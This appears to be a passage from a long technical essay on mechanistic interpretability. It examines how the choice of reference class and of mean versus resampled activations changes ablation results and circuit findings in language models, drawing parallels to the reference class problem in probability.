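An index mean leaves this constant unchanged. Zero ablation would change it, so Li and Janson exempt the first token from it. They explain that heads may attend to this token when no other token gives a strong signal, and they regard it as part of the architecture. Setting its activation to zero could disrupt these heads even though doing so removes no information about the prompt.

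Without a padding token, the first token is an ordinary word such as "Then" or "After". This word is constant within a template, so a template mean leaves its activation unchanged, while an index mean across templates averages the activations of different opening words.

For an all-positions mean, the size of the first activation also matters. Suppose a component outputs 101 at the first token and 1 at every other token. Its mean over a prompt of $n$ tokens is

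$$\frac{101 + (n - 1)}{n} = 1 + \frac{100}{n}.$$

The mean is 6 for prompts of 20 tokens, six times the component's output at any token after the first, and 1.1 for passages of 1,000 tokens. Two researchers could therefore get very different replacement values from the same kind of text just because one cut it into shorter pieces. If they leave the first token out of the average, both get 1.

Li and Janson took a similar precaution when they used one constant for all positions. They started from an average over tokens after the ninth, because early positions may have peculiar effects, and they didn't ablate the first token. Excluding the first token from the average is sensible for a component that only needs a typical value at ordinary words. To test whether the model depends on having a fixed token to attend to, a researcher would have to ablate that token deliberately. An index mean could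 not detect this dependence.

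## Taking the mean of a class or a sample from it

Two researchers who use the same reference class, down to the template and token position, can still get different results if one inserts the class's mean activation and the other inserts activations sampled from the class one at a time.

### Three quantities

Let $f(x, y)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ when the ablated component has activation $y$ (written $M_A(x, y)$ in earlier formulas), and let $y$ vary over the reference class. Three quantities could count as the typical result.

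| Quantity | Formula | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the mean activation | $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$ | mean ablation |
| Output at one sampled activation | $f(x, y)$ | resample ablation with one draw |
| Average output over samples | $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$ | resample ablation repeated over many draws |

If the output depended linearly on $y$, the output at the mean activation would equal the average output. But neural networks aren't linear. Many pass a neuron's input through the function $\max(0, y)$, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose $f$ is this function and $y$ is 1 or −1 equally often. The mean activation is 0, so the output at the mean is 0. A single sampled activation gives an output of either 1 or 0, and the average of these is 0.5.

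Mean ablation and a single draw both miss the average output by exactly 0.5. Averaging the outputs of 100 draws typically reduces the error to about 0.05. Mean ablation still returns 0, however precisely the researcher knows the mean, because it averages the activations before applying the function instead of averaging the function's outputs.

For a smooth function of a single number, the gap is approximately

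$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)] - f(x, \mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x, \mu)\, \text{Var}(y),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $y$ and $f''$ is the curvature of $f$ at that point. The choice between a mean and a sample therefore tends to matter less in a narrow class, such as one position in one template, where activations vary less.

The neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones are a real example of $y = \pm 1$, because resampling them from a balanced class gives doses near 1 or −1. If the doses were exactly 1 or −1, their variance would be 1, but Ahmad and colleagues measured 1.35 to 2.48. Later components respond almost linearly between −1 and 1, so mean ablation and the average over many draws should roughly agree within that range, but they can differ when draws fall below −1.

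### Is the mean only a shortcut?

Some researchers regard mean ablation and single-draw resampling as two ways to estimate the average output with little compute. On this view, the goal is to learn how the model behaves over the whole reference class, and the output at the mean activation doesn't matter in itself. Defenders of the mean reply that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just overwrite an activation, and that a single draw pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. For example, a name mover with a resampled activation might promote "Anna", while its mean activation promotes no name in particular.

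Both sides have a point, but one compares the mean with a single draw and the other with the average over many draws. A single draw does favour "Anna", but the average doesn't, because other draws favour other names. Averaging takes one run of the model per draw, so 100 draws for each prompt take 100 runs, while mean ablation takes one.

Whether one draw per prompt is enough depends on the score. The logit difference is a linear function of the model's output, so if we use a fresh draw for each of 1,000 prompts and average the logit differences, the quirks of individual draws largely cancel and the result estimates the average output. Promoting "Anna" also needn't change the logit difference, because it compares two other names. One draw per prompt works less well for KL divergence, which counts every wrongly promoted name as damage, so the damage from "Anna" on one prompt doesn't cancel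 the damage from "Tom" on the next.

Squared error shows this exactly. If $t$ is the intact model's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,y) - t)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)] - t\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(f(x,y)\big).$$

Scoring each draw separately adds the variance of the outputs to the error of the average output. The errors in the $\max(0, y)$ example are as follows.

| Intact activation | Intact output | Error at the mean activation | Average error over single draws | Error of the average output |
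|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation makes the component look essential on half of the prompts and useless on the other half. Resampling gives the same error on both halves. Both methods average 0.5 over all prompts, so a researcher who reports only the average would miss the difference.

### Arguments for resampling

Supporters of resampling have three objections to using the mean. The first is that the component may never output the mean. If a head's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, far from all of them, and later components were not trained to handle that value.

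Mean ablation can therefore distort the score in either direction. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and one of its components is irrelevant to the houses under test. Setting that component to its mean activation, however, happens to raise the predicted prices. This increases the error on houses that the model already overvalues, which makes the component look useful, and reduces the error on houses that it undervalues, which makes the component look harmful. Resampling would avoid this effect because it uses activations that the component really takes.

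The last objection is that a constant can hide how much the model relies on a component's variation. A model might normally use modules 1 and 2 but have learned to fall back on module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, could teach it to do this. If module 2's mean output is also zero, mean ablation triggers the fallback and the model performs almost as well, so module 2 looks unnecessary. A resampled activation doesn't trigger the fallback, so the model keeps using module 2, which now supplies information about the wrong input, and the model's performance drops. Those who make this argument admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

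The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a resampled activation is realistic on its own but usually not in combination with the model's other activations. For example, an activation for "Anna" is ordinary in a sentence about Anna but not in one about John and Mary. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer typically almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model would never produce.

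### What a sampled activation inserts

The two sides disagree about how to interpret the drop in performance in the fallback example. Supporters of resampling take it as evidence that module 2 matters, while Li and Janson would attribute at least part of it to spoofing, the insertion of false information.

They describe two kinds of spoofing. A replacement can conflict with what other components supply, putting later components in a situation that never arose in training. It can also make the model treat the prompt as a different one, even when all the activations are consistent with one another.

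Suppose a model has to choose among 100 equally likely names, and the correct one is "Mary". If an ablation only deletes the information about which name is correct, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 1/100, and its loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is about 4.6. If the ablation instead supplies consistent evidence for "Anna", the model might give "Anna" 90% and divide the rest equally among the other 99 names. "Mary" then gets about 0.1%, and the loss is about 6.9. Both ablations remove the same information about "Mary", so the additional 2.3 comes from the false evidence for "Anna".

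As noted earlier, resample ablation can never do less damage on average than the best constant. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the loss gap when a constant $a$ replaces the component's activation on every prompt. Resampling picks such a constant at random and independently of the prompt, so

$$\Delta_{\text{resample}} = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim R}\big[g(A(X'))\big] \geq \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{optimal}}.$$

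The best constant gives later components no more information about the prompt than a random draw does, so Li and Janson attribute all of the loss gap beyond the optimal gap to spoofing. By this accounting, their results for indirect object identification imply that spoofing caused about 67% of the median component's loss gap under mean ablation and 82% under resampling.

The difference between mean and resample ablation was larger when they ablated most of the model. They searched for circuits of 1,000 connections separately for each kind of ablation. The loss gap with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled activations, so the gap under resampling was about three times the gap under mean ablation. Conflicting replacements from many components may compound one another, but the difference may also arise because the circuits were not the same.

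Treating the excess as spoofing assumes that the best constant shows what pure deletion would do. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimal constant may instead activate mechanisms that the model wasn't using for the task. In the fallback example, the best constant for module 2 is probably zero, which brings in module 3. The small loss gap would correctly show that the model works without module 2, but not that the intact model doesn't use it. Resampling better detects the model's reliance on module 2, though the size of the drop also depends on how misleading the sampled values are.

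### Means and samples on the published circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the test in which Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored 87%, but with activations resampled from the three-name prompts. They compared the results with those from ablating with means over 100 of those prompts. Faithfulness was systematically lower under resampling. The difference was highly significant when they ablated whole heads ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not when they ablated individual connections.

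The drop under resampling is closely related to the rise in faithfulness with more prompts in the mean, because a mean over only a few prompts is still partly a random sample. If $\bar{y}_n$ is the mean of $n$ independent draws from $R$, the formula for the size of the disturbance becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A - \bar{y}_n)^2\big] = \text{Var}_D(A) + (\mu_D - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}_R(A)}{n}.$$

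Ablating with the mean of $n$ sampled activations is resample ablation when $n = 1$, and it approaches ablation with the exact mean as $n$ grows. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts, which leaves about a seventh of the sampling variance, so their 87% might have been higher for the same circuit if they had used more three-name prompts.

If later components responded linearly, sampling noise would raise the logit difference on some draws and lower it on others, and these errors would cancel on average. A systematic drop in the average score therefore suggests that nonlinearity matters. One plausible source is the normalisation that transformers apply to the residual stream before each component. Random variation from the ablated heads makes the stream's vector longer on average, so rescaling it to a standard length would shrink the circuit's own signal.

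The faithfulness score also depends on whether a researcher averages before or after computing the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Miller and colleagues found that computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the ratios is 288%, because the second prompt's ratio is 500%.

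Scores for real prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher for prompts that name the repeated person first, as the John-and-Mary sentence does. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A more precise mean activation wouldn't remove this variation, since much of it may come from differences between the prompts.

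### How much circuits change with the data

The prompts used to find a circuit are a sample as well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would change with different data. For a connection $e$, a task prompt $x$ and its counterfactual prompt $x'$, they define the importance score

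$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e$ is the value that the connection carries and $Y$ is the task score. Circuit discovery averages this score over many pairs of prompts and then applies a selection rule to decide which connections to keep.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. The average is still useful, because its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But the selection rule either keeps or drops each connection, so even a small error can add or remove one that is close to the cutoff.

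Méloux and colleagues then tested how stable whole circuits were. They used a gradient-based method on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a sentence with a later year. They changed the data in three ways:

- Bootstrap resampling: they drew 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others.
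- Distribution shift: they drew new datasets from the same broader distribution of prompts.
- Paraphrase: they reworded the prompts.

They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The table also converts each overlap into how many connections two 100-connection circuits would share.

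| Change to the data | Average overlap | Shared connections out of 100 | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72 | 0.440 |
| Distribution shift | 0.790 | 88 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 89 | 0.150 |

Oddly, reusing the same prompts changed the circuits more than introducing new ones did. The averages cover different combinations of model and task, but this doesn't explain the pattern, which also holds on the five combinations that all three tests share (overlaps of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80). A difference between the underlying datasets might explain it. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the average circuit error was 0.66 in the bootstrap test and 0.15 with new datasets, which seems too large a gap for reshuffling alone to produce. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that circuits are more robust to new wording than to resampling.

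The differences between models and tasks are more informative. Under bootstrap resampling, the overlap was 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small but only 0.33 for the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Most of the combinations they tested fall below 0.8.

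### Small samples and different classes

These bootstrap results affect how we should read comparisons between replacement values. Méloux and colleagues also varied the replacement while keeping the data fixed. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the method found 28 connections using a mean as the replacement and 16 using counterfactual activations. We can infer from the reported overlap of 0.571 that all 16 were among the 28. Using a separate mean for each token position, the method found 33, and their overlap with the 28 was only 0.298.

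This apparently strong disagreement between two reference classes may come partly from the sample of prompts, because bootstrap circuits for the same model and task had an average overlap of 0.33 even when the class stayed the same. Comparing a single circuit from each class can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the classes and how much from the sample. A researcher would need to repeat the search many times within each class and check whether circuits from different classes differ more than circuits from the same class do.

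For mean activations, we can separate the two sources of disagreement exactly. Suppose a researcher estimates a component's mean from $n_1$ prompts in class $R_1$ and $n_2$ prompts in class $R_2$, all drawn independently. The expected squared difference between the estimates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\mu}_1 - \hat{\mu}_2)^2\big] = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}_{R_1}(A)}{n_1} + \frac{\text{Var}_{R_2}(A)}{n_2}.$$

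Adding prompts shrinks the last two terms towards zero but doesn't affect $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$. The same is true of Venn's figures for Madeira. Records of another million Englishmen and another million consumptives would make both percentages more precise, but they would still support opposite conclusions.

The invented head B from earlier has a mean of 0.2 over general text and 4 over the three-name prompts, which shows how large the remaining term can be. With 100 independent samples of general text, the standard error of the general-text mean is about 0.09, and with 10,000 it is about 0.009. Bootstrap resampling would reveal this uncertainty but not the gap of 3.8 between the classes, because every bootstrap dataset comes from the class the researcher has already chosen.

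## Whether a component is necessary apart from any reference class

If more data can't make two reference classes agree, we might ask which one shows whether a component is really necessary. Researchers often write as though this question had an answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity" and treats mean ablation as a variant with the same core principle of removing the head and measuring what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), on how language models compensate for ablated parts, suggests that degraded performance under ablation is a reasonable definition of importance. The definition doesn't mention a replacement value, but the experiments needed one, and it came from 15 other prompts in the dataset.

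### An argument in four premises

The reference class problem gives a reason to think that "this component is necessary" is an incomplete claim:

1. Every activation belongs to many reference classes.
2. The typical values of these classes differ.
3. The damage that an ablation does depends on the replacement value.
4. Neither the model's weights nor the input singles out one class.

So the claim has no definite truth value until someone names a class.

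This argument is assembled here from the two literatures. Venn's remarks about John Smith suggest the first and last premises, and the middle two come from work on ablation. Miller and colleagues come close to the conclusion for circuits when they argue that a set of prompts alone does not define the optimal circuit. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make a similar case about a model's inputs. They study Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features of an input and use a reference distribution to fill in features treated as missing. They argue that anyone who wants an explanation must choose this distribution consciously, because different choices produce different explanations.

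### When the classes agree

It is hard to deny that every activation belongs to many classes, but the argument is only interesting if the classes that researchers have some reason to use lead to different verdicts. If any class counted, a researcher could collect only the prompts on which a name mover writes "Anna", much as one can build a class from Flint and the dachshunds that died young. By choosing prompts this freely, one could produce almost any average within the range of the head's outputs and reverse many verdicts.

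Even then, the disagreement may be too small to matter. Suppose we call a component necessary if its loss gap is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $\Delta_R$ be the gap when the replacement is $\mu_R$, the mean over class $R$, and suppose that moving the replacement by one unit changes the expected loss by at most $K$. Then for any two classes,

$$|\Delta_R - \Delta_{R'}| \leq K \, \lVert \mu_R - \mu_{R'} \rVert.$$

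If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance between $\Delta_R$ and $\tau$, both classes give the same verdict.

The right-hand side can be small because the means are close together or because later components don't use the difference between them. In the compiled X-Proportion model, for example, the disputed edge carries information about letters and positions, but the head uses only the positions. The edge's average would differ between sequences with many x's and sequences with few, but swapping one average for the other would change nothing.

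A drop in performance can also be so large that it exceeds the threshold under two quite different replacements. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it ranks highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Zero ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% and the arithmetic score by 60.2%, while mean ablation lowered them by 36.3% and 55.4%. The results of the two methods differ by four to five points, about as much as results vary between random subsamples of the data. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6% and barely affected arithmetic, so the five top-ranked heads count as necessary under both methods for any threshold between roughly 10% and 35%.

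This experiment compares zero ablation with ablation to a single mean, so it doesn't compare reference classes. Because the paper otherwise uses zero ablation throughout, the experiment tests whether the five heads found that way still matter under mean ablation, which might have picked out a different five. Still, the agreement suggests that most of the damage came from losing what varies between problems, unless the heads' means were close to zero anyway. Every constant replacement removes that variation, so other reference classes would probably give similar results for these heads.

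The premises about typical values and damage are therefore true in general, but they don't always change the conclusion about whether a component is necessary. The dependence on a replacement value looks harmless for the five heads in Llama. It does matter for the invented head B, where the damage from ablation is zero under the counterfactual mean and 3.8 under the general-text mean.

### Does training single out a class?

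Someone might object to the last premise because training adjusted every later component to work with a head's outputs on the training data. The head's average over that data therefore seems to have a special status that an average over a few hundred invented sentences lacks.

I think this objection is right about where the weights came from, but it doesn't identify a single class, because the training data doesn't determine which token positions or contexts to average over. For a head's activation at the second "John" in the running example, we could average the head's activations in the training data over all tokens, all names, all repeated names, or all repeated names in sentences about giving. These averages may all be different.

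Many current models also train in stages on different data. In one experiment, *Thinking Sparks!* further trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of reasoning traces. Many heads joined the circuit for competition problems during this stage, about half of them within the first 100 steps. The weights of such a head depend on both the original text and the reasoning traces, so "the average over the training data" could mean an average over either dataset or over some mixture of the two.

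A reference class can also be the wrong one for a particular question even if it shaped the model. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes this point about explaining a rejection. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns 40,000 a year, when the average income is 30,000 across the training set and 50,000 among accepted applicants. The applicant's income counts in their favour when compared with everyone in the training set, but against them when compared with the accepted applicants. An applicant who wants to know why others got a loan needs the second comparison, even though the model learned from everyone. The paper concludes that the comparison set should depend on the question.

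Li and Janson discuss a case in which training singles out a replacement value. If training regularly sets a component's output to zero, as dropout can, later components learn to treat zero as a sign that the component carries no information. Zero ablation then measures the effect of losing the component's information without adding false information. But retraining an existing model this way produces a different model, so the results may not apply to the original. Dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each of them look less necessary. Training here singles out a value without using a reference class, so this case is more an exception to the need for a class than a way of choosing one.

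Their optimal constant still depends on a reference class, even though the weights and the task prompts determine it. Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as the unique answer to how well the model could perform on a task without the component. That answer depends on $D$, the set of task prompts, and a prompt belongs to many such sets. The John-and-Mary sentence could be one of many sentences about giving, or one of many that repeat a name. Li and Janson also concede that they don't define importance precisely, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of it is canonical.

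### Necessary under every reasonable class

Even if nothing singles out one reference class, a component might be necessary under all of them. It would then seem safe to call it necessary without naming a class.

No component is necessary for a single prompt under every reference class, because one class contains only that prompt, and its mean is the original activation. We can better test for necessity under every class if we require the same replacement, or the same random draw, for all the task prompts. Li and Janson show that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than the best constant. So if the gap with the best constant is above $\tau$, the gap is also above $\tau$ under every such mean and every independent resampling, whichever class supplied the values.

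We can see which components would pass this test when later components respond linearly and squared error measures the damage. In suitable units, the gap is then the size of the disturbance,

$$\Delta_R = \text{Var}_D(A) + (\mu_D - \mu_R)^2 \geq \text{Var}_D(A).$$

Suppose the threshold is 3, and a head outputs 2 on half of the task prompts and −2 on the other half. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. The gap is 4 if the reference mean is 0, and 5 if the reference mean is 1. No reference class gives a gap below 4, so the head is necessary under every class.

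The invented head A outputs 3 on every task prompt. Its gap is 9 with the counterfactual mean of 0 and 7.29 with the general-text mean of 0.3, but 0 with the task mean of 3. The test therefore excludes head A, as it would any component that has the same output on every task prompt.

To include head A, we would have to call the task mean unreasonable. The obvious reason is that it preserves the signal that a name has been repeated, but this is a fault only if detecting the repetition is part of the behaviour under study. Excluding the task mean because it makes an important component look useless would be circular. Kingma found the same circularity in the natural argument against giving heavy drinkers their own reference class.

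Starting from a purpose is a less circular way to decide what is reasonable. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) does this for input features. It recommends the marginal distribution for explaining the model itself. This distribution fills in missing features without regard to the others, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old with a doctorate. For explaining the system that the model describes, the paper recommends the conditional distribution, which avoids such combinations by taking the known features into account. If that system has a causal structure, it recommends a third distribution that reflects what would happen if someone changed a feature.

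Each of these distributions is reasonable for its purpose, so "necessary under every reasonable class" is still incomplete without a stated purpose. If we specify one, fewer classes are reasonable, and a component may well be necessary under all of them.

### Naming a class and choosing one

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separated the question of whether an event has one true probability from the question of which probability should guide a decision. The same distinction helps when asking whether a component is necessary apart from any reference class.

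We can settle whether a component is necessary by naming the reference class in the claim. Head A is necessary relative to the mean over the counterfactual prompts but not relative to the mean over the task prompts. Both claims can be true, just as Smith's different conditional probabilities can.

A complete claim should also specify whether the replacement is a mean or a sample. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows why in the case of input features. Shapley values split a prediction $f(x)$ into the average prediction and a contribution $\phi_i$ from each of the $d$ features:

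$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d.$$

The contributions therefore explain why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than its average prediction. But the model may not produce that average for any input. For example, a model that always outputs 0 or 1 might average 0.5. If we instead draw a particular input $r$ from the reference distribution, the contributions explain why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$, and $r$ is an input that could occur. Mean and resample ablation differ in the same way, since the component may never produce its mean activation.

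Even a complete list of such claims doesn't determine which component someone should edit or monitor. For example, in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroing a group of heads from the reasoning circuit of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of about one of the competition's 30 problems. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the scores on the AIME and three other benchmarks to zero.

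Suppose an engineer wants to monitor the model's mathematical reasoning and can watch only one of these groups. Based on these results, the engineer would choose the trivia heads. But replacing activations with their mean over mathematics problems would preserve whatever those heads contribute to every problem, and the trivia heads might then matter less than the reasoning heads. The paper gives some reason to doubt the collapse, because zeroing the trivia heads in the 7B version of the model raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 50.0. If the two replacements ranked the groups differently, each ranking would be correct for its own replacement value, and the engineer would still have to choose which one to act on.

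Choosing a replacement value is sometimes easier for editing than for monitoring. An engineer who plans to delete a head permanently knows what will replace its output and can test exactly that value. Monitoring leaves the head unchanged, so there is no planned replacement to test.

### Where the comparison with probability breaks down

An insurer uses a reference class to estimate something unknown, and records of more men aged fifty could show that the insurer's estimate of 80% is wrong. A researcher uses a reference class to set the value of a replacement activation. Because this value isn't an estimate, it can't be false, though it can be unsuitable for a test.

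Li and Janson describe the mean as a point estimate of the activation. They add that if the model's output is linear in the activation, with coefficients unrelated to the activation's value, no other constant causes a smaller expected squared change in the output. Calling the mean an estimate makes sense here, but the researcher doesn't need one, because running the model on the prompt gives the actual activation.

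The insurer uses a reference class to gain information about Smith, so a class that resembles him more closely is better as long as it has enough members. The researcher uses one to keep information about the prompt from reaching later components, so close resemblance is desirable only in the respects that the test is supposed to hold fixed.

It also explains why narrowing the class to a single case fails the insurer and the researcher for different reasons. The insurer would learn exactly what they want to know, but too late to use it. The researcher would get the original activation back, so the intervention would change nothing.

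The intervention can nearly disappear well before this limit. Li and Janson describe work on input features that makes replacements more realistic by conditioning on the other features. One method replaces a pixel with a value drawn from its distribution given the surrounding patch of the image. This leaves room for variation, because the patch doesn't fully determine the pixel. But the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron. If $A'$ is an independent draw from the distribution of $A$ given the other activations in the layer, then

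$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A - A')^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(A \mid \text{the other activations})\big].$$

Suppose a neuron's activation has a variance of 4 and the other neurons account for 99% of it, leaving a variance of 0.04. A draw conditioned on the other neurons then differs from the original activation by 0.08 in expected squared distance, compared with 8 for a draw that ignores them. The most realistic replacement would barely change the activation, so the neuron would look unnecessary.

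Finally, the researcher's choice of class changes what the model outputs, whereas the insurer's choice of table has no effect on how long Smith lives. The results for two classes are therefore observations from two different experiments, not rival estimates of one quantity. Smith lives only once, but the researcher can run the John-and-Mary sentence with the task mean, the counterfactual mean and the general-text mean, and see for which heads the verdict changes.

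## Proposed rules for choosing the reference class

A researcher who can report only one result per component needs a rule for choosing the reference class, and should preferably settle on it before seeing how each class affects the ranking. Philosophers of probability have proposed some rules, and interpretability researchers have proposed others along with their methods.

### The narrowest class with enough data

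Reichenbach's rule is appealing for ablation because a replacement taken from prompts that closely resemble the task prompt is less likely to conflict with the outputs of the other components. Li and Janson think this is the main reason researchers use counterfactual ablation so widely.

But a replacement that fits better also changes the activation less. Suppose a head's activation is a single number, and that the template, the name order and the names contribute to it independently, with variances of 5, 3 and 2. Replacing the activation with the mean of progressively narrower classes has the following effect.

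| Reference class | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| All task prompts | 10 |
| Same template | 5 |
| Same template and name order | 2 |
| Same template, name order and names | 0 |

If the damage is proportional to the squared change, and we call the head necessary when the change exceeds 4, then the head is necessary in the first two rows and unnecessary in the last two.

Requiring "enough data" doesn't stop the reference class from narrowing, because researchers can easily generate more prompts, and the rule gives a worse answer when they do. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, two name orders and 100 names give 297,000 combinations. Ten prompts for each, differing only in details such as the place and the object, would come to about three million. A researcher with that many prompts would replace a name mover's output with its average over prompts that have the same answer. That average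 would still favour "Mary", so the name movers would look unnecessary. A researcher with 1,000 prompts would have to stop at template and name order, with about 33 prompts per class, and could still find that the name movers matter.

Counterfactual prompts try to repair the rule of choosing by resemblance by narrowing the class in every respect except the one under test. But the researcher must then decide what is under test, so resemblance no longer selects the class. Close resemblance also doesn't remove every conflict. When Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for indirect object identification, the loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual activations, even though constants give later components no information about the prompt.

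### The training data

Averaging over the training data lets a researcher compute the means before choosing a task, which leaves less room to adjust the reference class until the expected heads rank highest. It also makes tasks easier to compare. With task means, the same head gets a different replacement on each task, and its rank may change for that reason alone.

The disadvantage of this rule is that it sets the same reference class regardless of what the researcher wants to find out. In a discussion of Miller and colleagues' work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that a mean over web text should work as well as zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Miller and colleagues agreed, and conceded that they had been imprecise in recommending "mean ablation" without naming a dataset. So the training data is a reasonable class for someone who wants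 to include that mechanism, but a poor one for someone who wants only the heads that determine whether the name is "Mary" or "John".

The commenter's equivalence between general-text mean ablation and zero ablation also depends on the component. It holds for the invented heads A and B because their general-text means, 0.3 and 0.2, are close to zero. If a head wrote a large constant on all text, zero ablation would remove that constant but general-text mean ablation would preserve it.

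A researcher who prefers training data could restrict it to passages where the next word should be a name. That would remove the disadvantage, but the researcher would again be choosing the reference class according to the question being studied.

### The question being asked

Miller and colleagues conclude from their experiments that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the John-and-Mary sentence, the choice of replacement determines whether the task includes deciding to output a name or only picking the right one.

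Another comment in the same discussion was that a sufficiently clear question has a correct kind of ablation. For example, zero ablation is correct if the question is how to reproduce the behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed, replying that this was the point they had been trying to make. The two positions are compatible because a clear question can settle the task, which a set of prompts leaves open.

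To choose a reference class, we have to state the question clearly enough to determine what the replacement should keep and what it should remove. If we want to know how the model picks the right name, given that a name is due, we need prompts in which a name is due but nothing indicates which one. The three-name prompts meet this condition, but the task prompts and general text don't.

Even so, several classes may fit the same question. Instead of introducing a third name, we could write "When John and Mary went to the store, the clerk bought flowers for". The next word could still be a name, and nothing in the prompt favours John or Mary. But a head that responds to the number of names would have a different average activation on these prompts, so it might look necessary with one class and unnecessary with the other. Researchers could settle whether counting names is part of the task by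 asking a more precise question, but they may not think of it until the two classes give different results.

A more serious problem is that almost every reference class suits some question. A researcher who averaged over the task prompts can say afterwards that the question was how the model distinguishes between task prompts. The rule can therefore catch a bad choice only if the researcher stated the question beforehand. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. Doing this before the ablation would make the rule much harder to satisfy by accident.

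### The hypothesis being tested

A researcher with a detailed hypothesis about what each component does can derive the reference classes from it. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a procedure for this in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It replaces activations with ones that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the model performs as well as before.

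In their example, the input is three numbers and a label. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, component D checks whether either condition holds, and component C is irrelevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are above 3, so we can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. We can't do the same for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. We can swap D's activations, since at least one condition holds for each input, and we can take C's activation from any input.

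The full procedure makes as many such replacements as it can:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and has a role in the hypothesis, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on the feature that the component supposedly represents.
3. Compute that component's activation by applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it, with the new input as the reference.
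4. For the components that supposedly don't matter, draw any input from the dataset and use their activations on it.
5. Score the resulting output against the label of the original reference input, and average over many repetitions.

If $v(x)$ is the feature that a component supposedly represents, its reference class on input $x$ is

$$R(x) = \{x' \in D : v(x') = v(x)\},$$

and an irrelevant component has the whole dataset $D$ as its class. Chan and colleagues report the result as the percentage of loss recovered,

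$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100,$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the labels relative to the model's outputs. A score near 100 means that the replacements barely affected the average loss.

In the running example, suppose we hypothesize that a duplicate token head represents only the position where the repeated name first occurred. We could then replace the head's activation with one from any prompt whose repeated name first occurred at the same position. This reference class follows from the hypothesis, so we don't have to judge which prompts are generally similar.

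This is close to Salmon's homogeneous class, in which no further division makes a difference to the outcome. The activations within $R(x)$ can differ, but replacing one with another shouldn't affect the behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Salmon also preferred the broadest homogeneous class, and here an irrelevant component gets the broadest class available. He had no way to check every possible division of a class, but random replacement checks many of them at once because it tends to change any property the hypothesis left out.

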